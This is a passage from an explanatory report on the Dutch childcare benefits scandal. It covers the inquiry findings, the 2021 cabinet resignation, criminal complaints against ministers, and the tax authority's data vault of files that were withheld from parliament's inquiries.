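Weekers and Wiebes blamed a "layer of loam", meaning that bad news did not rise through the civil service. The committee agreed that officials had told ministers too little, but found that ministers had also failed to ask probing questions and passed on few of the warnings to their successors. It listed ten moments when ministers or senior officials could have chosen differently. These included the decision to adopt the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, the years spent designing a new funding system while indebted parents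 got no help, the rejection of Palmen's advice in March 2017, and Snel's choice in June 2019 to wait for the Donner committee before compensating anyone.

### Information shaped by the desired outcome

The committee found that officials had supplied information selectively to parliament, in response to freedom-of-information requests, and in court files. At Rutte's hearing, Kuiken read him a text message that one of his advisers had sent on 1 July 2019. The adviser wrote that Omtzigt kept asking for documents that Snel could not give him because of the "Rutte doctrine". Rutte replied that he did not use that name, but believed that officials and ministers must be able to exchange papers freely until they reach a decision. The cabinet later told the House that it had found no other use of the term within the government.

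The government treated journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws the same way. They had requested documents in July 2019, and that autumn Snel wanted to withhold them until he could publish them with the cabinet's response to the Donner committee. Rutte's officials advised him to agree, even though the ministry would miss the legal deadline and might have to pay a penalty. Rutte agreed, and at his hearing he defended the decision as a limited delay that allowed the government to publish everything at once.

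Court files were also incomplete. In its January 2021 answers, the cabinet confirmed that a 2017 guide told new staff in the department's appeals team to leave the tips that started CAF cases off the list of documents for the court. It added that the official defending the case made the final selection later and often sent more documents. The State Advocate learned of the practice in September 2018 and advised generous disclosure in the CAF 11 cases.

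### From the report to the resignation

Omtzigt (2021) called the findings the harshest that his party's MPs had seen in seventy years of parliamentary investigations, in *Er is iets fundamenteels mis in ons land*. Snel had already resigned in December 2019, mainly over how parents had been allowed to see their files. The report put pressure on those still in politics. Asscher, who was to lead Labour into the election of 17 March 2021, apologised and at first stayed on, but he withdrew on 14 January under continuing pressure.

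His departure made it harder for the cabinet to stay. The magazine LINDA. reported that in a survey of 30,000 members of the television programme EenVandaag's opinion panel, 48% wanted the cabinet to resign and 46% thought it could remain. Most supporters of the four coalition parties wanted it to remain.

The cabinet resigned the next day. In his letter to the King, Rutte (2021) cited the seriousness and extent of the failures and said the cabinet had to draw the most far-reaching political conclusion. In *Statement by Prime Minister Mark Rutte on the government's resignation*, Rutte (2021) said that if the whole system had failed, only the cabinet as a whole could take responsibility. Wiebes, by then minister of Economic Affairs, left the government immediately because he felt a special responsibility as a former state secretary of Finance.

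The others stayed on as a caretaker cabinet, since a Dutch cabinet that resigns remains in office until a new one replaces it. Rutte told the House that a caretaker cabinet should show restraint on new policy and legislation, and that the House would decide which proposals to consider, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president over het aftreden van het kabinet*. He intended to keep fighting the coronavirus and compensating parents. In Leiden University's *Rutte cannot fully hide behind indirect responsibility* (2021), Wim Voermans, a professor of constitutional law, agreed that a caretaker cabinet must be able to deal with a medical emergency.

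### Was the resignation symbolic?

The election was already due in two months, and resigning did not bring it forward. Rutte remained prime minister and the VVD's lead candidate. In late December, a poll for EenVandaag had given his four-party coalition 81 of the 150 seats, more than it held. A columnist in Wynia's Week called the resignation opportunistic and recalled that, two weeks before it, even Dijkhoff had said on the radio that resigning so close to an election would be highly symbolic.

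In the debate of 19 January, Geert Wilders of the PVV complained that lesser figures had fallen while the man who had been in charge for ten years carried on. SP leader Lilian Marijnissen argued that the cabinet had resigned only when staying began to look worse. Farid Azarkan of DENK objected to the idea that parents were victims of "the system". He argued that officials acting for ministers had broken the law, for instance by taking eighteen months to deal with an objection.

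Dijkhoff replied that he had always understood the case for resigning on the basis of the report, but had worried about the pandemic. He changed his mind when opposition parties signalled they would keep supporting the necessary measures. He thought voters should decide whether Rutte deserved another term. LINDA. reported that health minister Hugo de Jonge called resignation the only way to do justice to what had happened to the parents.

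The critics were right that the cabinet gave up little power. But a wish to please the coalition's own voters does not explain the decision, because most of them wanted the cabinet to stay. The stronger case for resigning rests on the constitutional rule that ministers answer to parliament for what their departments do, even when they did not know about it. If the cabinet had stayed after such findings, that rule would have looked optional. But a collective resignation treated ministers who had ignored warnings the same as colleagues who had had nothing to do with the benefit.

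### The criminal complaint

Some parents wanted individual ministers to answer in court. On 12 January 2021 their lawyer, Vasco Groeneveld, filed a criminal complaint against Snel, Wiebes, Asscher, Hoekstra and Van Ark on behalf of twenty victims. On 3 February he added 67 complainants and a complaint against Rutte. The parents argued that the ministers had known, or should have known, about unlawful practices and had failed to stop them.

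They relied on two articles of the criminal code that apply only to ministers and state secretaries. A minister who deliberately fails to carry out the constitution or the law risks up to three years in prison. If the failure is due to gross negligence, the maximum is six months' detention. Only the government or the House can order such a prosecution. The procurator general, Jos Silvis, therefore examined the complaint to advise the minister of Justice on whether to open a criminal investigation.

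Silvis found no reasonable suspicion of a crime and advised that the complaint gave no sound basis for an investigation. He accepted that ministers have no general immunity from these charges, but argued that the articles must be read narrowly because lawmakers had originally wanted to make ministers answerable for carrying out unlawful orders from the King. On the parents' reading, a minister could commit a crime by not overturning an official's decision as soon as it seemed that it might be unlawful. The courts had also upheld many of the department's decisions, which made it hard to argue that ministers knew the decisions were illegal.

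Much of the alleged conduct was also too old to prosecute. The complaint relied heavily on *Ongekend onrecht*, but prosecutors may not use testimony given to a parliamentary inquiry as evidence, and Silvis thought the same should apply to findings based mainly on that testimony. The parents' best source on what ministers had known was therefore largely unusable in a criminal court. The House could still order a prosecution if it judged political accountability insufficient.

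## What changed in disclosure and what stayed hidden after 2021

The cabinet published its response to *Ongekend onrecht* on 15 January 2021, the day it resigned. In it, the cabinet promised to stop withholding officials' personal policy views under the Rutte doctrine and to publish the internal memos behind ministers' decisions. Later that year, ministries began attaching such memos to the letters and bills they sent to the House.

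By 2026 the Ministry of Finance was handling MPs' requests for documents differently. That August its two state secretaries, Eelco Eerenberg and Sandra Palmen-Schlangen, answered MPs' questions about the data vault, a closed-off store of tens of millions of tax authority files. Palmen-Schlangen is the lawyer who wrote the 2017 memo on CAF 11. In *Antwoord Kamervragen over datakluis*, Eerenberg and Palmen-Schlangen (2026) accepted that a single MP can ask for a specific document under Article 68, as Omtzigt and eight colleagues had argued in February 2020. They named tax secrecy and other people's privacy as possible reasons not to publish a document, but did not name officials' opinions as one.

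By then, the ministry had sent the House internal emails and a legal memo about the vault. It also offered MPs the drafts of an outside investigation and the comments on them, but only in confidence. Leijten had objected to that condition in 2019.

The new policy helps only with documents that officials look for. In 2022, a year after the cabinet's promise, the tax authority did not search the vault when it gathered documents for the second inquiry.

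### The cabinet minutes of 2019

Even after the promise, it was still unclear what ministers had done before 2021. In March 2021 a press photographer took a picture of notes from the coalition talks that included the words "position Omtzigt, job elsewhere". Rutte denied talking about Omtzigt, but a week later he had to admit that he had.

In April RTL Nieuws obtained minutes of cabinet meetings. According to DutchNews's account of the RTL story, ministers had deliberately withheld crucial information from parliament to shield officials from criticism. They had also worried that compensating thousands of parents would set a precedent, and complained that Omtzigt was overzealous and unfair. The opposition took these complaints, and Hoekstra's remark about trying to make Omtzigt see reason, as signs that the cabinet had wanted to silence him. Leijten pointed out that in the January debate Rutte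 had accepted all the 2020 inquiry's conclusions except that the government had withheld information for political reasons. She said the minutes showed that his denial was a lie.

Rutte replied that the cabinet's account of events was neither unusual nor improper. Hoekstra, by then leader of the CDA, conceded that the affair had not improved trust in politics but declined to discuss his conduct as finance minister. The cabinet published the minutes on 26 April.

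Hoekstra's remark does not prove that anyone silenced Omtzigt. Ministers often try to win over MPs from their own party, and Omtzigt kept asking questions. But he was asking for facts, not opposing a bill, so if Hoekstra had persuaded him, the House would have scrutinised Hoekstra's own ministry less closely.

### Parliament's part in the hard line

The second inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), on 26 February 2024. It concluded that parliament and the press had encouraged harsh anti-fraud policy. News reports about fraud led MPs to demand tougher measures, with little thought for people who had only made mistakes.

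Omtzigt and Leijten were both MPs when the hard line developed. Leijten mainly covered health care for the SP. Omtzigt spoke on tax for the CDA, then in opposition, and was among those who pressed Weekers over the Bulgarian fraud in 2013. Demands for action against an organised gang added to the pressure under which Weekers announced stricter checks, though demanding this is different from wanting parents to lose a year's benefit over a missing signature.

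In January 2025 the cabinet promised the House yearly reports on how it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations, and it sent the first in July 2025. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the committee on Social Affairs raised the promise at three meetings between March and July 2026, before the ministry wrote again on 8 July.

### Why the tax authority closed off its old files

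Eerenberg and Palmen told the House on 15 April 2026, in Ministerie van Financiën's *Update Datakluis* (2026), that the tax authority had not searched the data vault for either the 2020 inquiry or the second inquiry. Samples had confirmed that the vault contained documents the second inquiry should have received.

The vault dates from 2019. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since May 2018, but the tax authority was far behind in clearing out old personal data. It could not simply delete the files, because Dutch archive law required it to keep some of them and nobody had worked out which. Officials therefore moved old files in bulk from shared network drives to a closed environment, selecting them by criteria such as age without looking at the contents. The government told the House about the vault twice in 2019, so its existence was never secret.

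BDO (2026), the accountancy firm that the ministry hired to reconstruct what had happened, found that officials had meant to sort the files later but had done little about it. The directorates that owned the files often did not know what was in the vault. Responsibility for the vault moved between units, and in March 2022 the IT unit that ran it had no design or user documentation for it.

The April letter gave the size of the vault as at least 64 million files, which exaggerates how much there is to read. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2026), sent on 22 May, about 44 million of the files were by-products of filling the vault and probably had little content. About 19.6 million were substantive, and ZIP and similar files among them contained another 4.7 million, for a total of about 24.3 million.

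Only 195,089 of the 19.6 million files, or 1%, came from the Benefits department. Most of the rest came from other parts of the tax authority and from customs. The 1% may understate how much the vault holds on the scandal, because CAF was a tax authority team and papers on its cases could be in other directorates' folders.

BDO found that officials had deleted 284,001 files from the vault, nearly all belonging to the directorate for small and medium-sized businesses. Most were audit files that officials destroyed around December 2024. Eerenberg and Palmen-Schlangen replied that these audits had ended before 2013, that the files were past their seven-year limit, and that no order to preserve records covered them. The tax authority had lifted its general halt on destroying records in March 2024, though the halt still applied to the Benefits department.

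BDO also examined a second closed data store. In May 2020, after the ministry had filed a criminal complaint against its own tax authority, officials copied the mailboxes and network folders of 1,020 people involved with benefits, in case prosecutors needed them. BDO found no sign that anyone used the copies afterwards, and officials did not search them for the second inquiry. This omission may matter less than the vault, because ordinary searches could still reach the originals.

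### The questions of 2022

In February 2022 the second inquiry demanded documents on anti-fraud policy going back to 1992. In May the tax authority's search team asked each directorate to list the drives and mailboxes that might hold relevant material, including old archives and any folders they were unsure about.

On 22 June an employee replied that the directorate had moved its files from before 2014 to the vault in October 2019. The employee said that relevant documents could well be there, given the period under investigation, and asked whether the search would find them or whether there was another solution. It was the second time that month the employee had raised the matter. At a coordination meeting the next day, someone else asked what to do about data vaults, where only the titles of documents were visible. BDO found no record of an answer. The search team replied to the employee's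 email on 20 September but ignored the question about the vault.

The search could not have found the files even by chance. When officials moved a document to the vault, they left a small web page (an HTML file) in its place, with a link for requesting the original. The search team looked only for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF and plain text files, so it skipped these pages. BDO attributed the choice of file types to the software's limits and the need to finish in time. Those reasons explain the original search plan, but not why nobody changed it after the warnings in June.

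### Nine months before the House knew

The vault came up again in July 2025, when staff sorting old archives noticed folder names that suggested a link with the second inquiry. An official told Palmen about this by telephone late that month, and a memo dated 31 July informed both state secretaries. The then state secretary for tax read it on 8 August and Palmen on 17 August.

At that point nobody had confirmed that the vault contained documents the inquiry should have received. The tax authority confirmed this by taking samples at the end of 2025. A legal analysis followed in February 2026, and the House was informed in April. Eerenberg and Palmen-Schlangen wrote that they had wanted to inform the House as fully and carefully as possible, but regretted that the process had clearly taken too long. The House could have decided for itself what to make of an unconfirmed suspicion, yet it had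 to wait more than three months even after the samples confirmed it.

The information inspectorate, which supervises government records, also heard nothing until April. *En maar blijven liegen*, an article on BNNVARA's opinion site Joop, relayed an RTL Nieuws report based on documents released under the Open Government Act. In late September 2025, officials discussed whether to inform the inspectorate, which was then keeping the Benefits department under extra supervision. The advice was to leave the vault out of a letter to the inspectorate and to telephone it only once the matter became public. The ministry has since admitted it should have told the inspectorate earlier. The inspectorate said reporting the vault was desirable but not compulsory.

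### Accident or intent

SP leader Jimmy Dijk challenged the state secretaries over an explanation they had given in May 2026, before BDO reported. According to *Vragen van het lid Jimmy Dijk (SP) aan de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2026), they had said that the vault came to light "by chance" during a clean-up and that a technical error in the search software had made the documents untraceable.

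The clean-up brought the vault back to the ministry's attention in 2025. But people BDO interviewed said that the organisation had left the vault to a few specialists, such as data coordinators and archivists, rather than forgotten it. The "technical error" was a choice of file types. In their August answers, the state secretaries called it very wrong that the tax authority had ignored the vault despite these warnings.

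They also wrote that BDO's report did not show that anyone had deliberately withheld information. That is accurate, but BDO had expressly refrained from drawing conclusions about anyone's conduct. It had less than six weeks, and the ministry drew up the list of interviewees, who took part voluntarily. The lack of a finding on intent therefore does little to clear the officials, but Joop was wrong to suggest that BDO had already found deliberate concealment.

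The RTL documents are better evidence of intent, but only for 2025, when officials chose not to tell the inspectorate what they had found. They do not show why the search team left out the vault in 2022.

The contents of the withheld documents are also unknown. In his questions, Dijk said the investigation had found that the vault contained raw data behind discriminatory selection criteria, and that officials had illegally shared this data with banks and others. The state secretaries answered that they did not yet know what the rest of the files contained or whether anyone had shared data from them.

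### Calls for a criminal investigation

Omtzigt and Leijten had both left the House by then, but they returned to the subject in a 2026 radio item. NPO Radio 1's *Omtzigt over de achtergehouden documenten toeslagenschandaal* puts the words "This is a crime" below their names and quotes Omtzigt as saying it is a crime not to provide documents to a parliamentary inquiry. After the RTL report, he spoke of a deliberate cover-up. He also saw a pattern in the timing of BDO's report, which the ministry sent to the House on 10 July, just after the summer recess began. The state secretaries said they had received the report on 6 July and sent it straight after the cabinet discussed it.

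It is a crime to knowingly withhold documents from an inquiry, but not to overlook them. In late August the lawyer Merijn van Leeuwen filed a criminal complaint on behalf of two organisations representing hundreds of parents and business owners. Dagblad010's *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis* (2026) reported that the complaint accused officials at the ministry, the tax authority and the Benefits department of withholding or embezzling evidence, which carries up to four and a half years in prison.

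In the House debate on 10 September, opposition parties argued that the ministry should have gone to the prosecutors itself. Dijk demanded a criminal investigation into the obstruction of the inquiry, according to Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026). Eerenberg refused to file a complaint against his own officials until it was certain that they had acted intentionally. He called filing one an exceptionally heavy measure, Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026) reported the same day. That is a high bar, because establishing intent is one purpose of a criminal investigation. He and Palmen had themselves noted in August that anyone can report a suspected crime.

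Eerenberg preferred to wait for further work by BDO and for a committee under the former MP Senna Maatoug. BDO was chosen to avoid a conflict of interest, since it had never investigated the tax authority before, but the ministry was still its client. The state secretaries gave Maatoug's committee more freedom in Ministerie van Financiën's *Datakluis* (2026), the letter that accompanied BDO's report. The committee would have access to all the information it needed, including files covered by tax secrecy, and could approach the House directly. It was due to start by 1 October 2026.

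Some MPs wanted more distance from the Ministry of Finance. On the day of the debate, Dijk (2026) proposed placing the committee under the Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's department, in *Motie van het lid Jimmy Dijk c.s. over de commissie-Maatoug*. Moinat and Schilder (2026) called for a criminal complaint in *Motie van de leden Moinat en Schilder over aangifte doen*. Van Eijk (2026) made a milder proposal in *Motie van het lid Van Eijk c.s. over de uitkomsten*, asking for a careful and transparent legal assessment once the follow-up investigation was complete.

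By 10 July a specialist firm had indexed 9.8 million files of the types used in the 2022 search. The ministry planned to run the second inquiry's original searches on them so that the committee could begin with the results.

### Parents' access to their own files

Parents had been complaining about incomplete files since before Snel resigned. The problem surfaced again when Trouw and RTL Nieuws reported on an internal memo from September 2025, in which the Benefits department warned that affected parents did not receive all the relevant documents. In *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*, De Kruif reported for RTL that, according to State Secretary Palmen's spokesperson, the memo had "never reached" her. Eight years earlier, Palmen's own memo about the department's treatment of parents had also not reached the state secretary at the time.

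The vault made the problem harder to solve, because the department could no longer be sure that a file was complete. In July 2026 the ministry decided not to close any request for vault documents until it knew what the vault contained, and it would consider with Maatoug's committee whether to reopen settled requests. When MPs asked when parents could see the papers about themselves, Eerenberg (2026) promised access as soon as possible in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Eerenberg (Financiën)* but gave no date. He added that the discovery would not affect earlier decisions recognising parents as victims, and that a parent's own account would remain the starting point for compensation.

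On 24 June 2026 the Council of State ruled in one case that it saw no reason to suspend the proceedings or order research into the vault. A parent in a similar position could therefore lose before anyone has checked whether the vault holds documents that would have helped.
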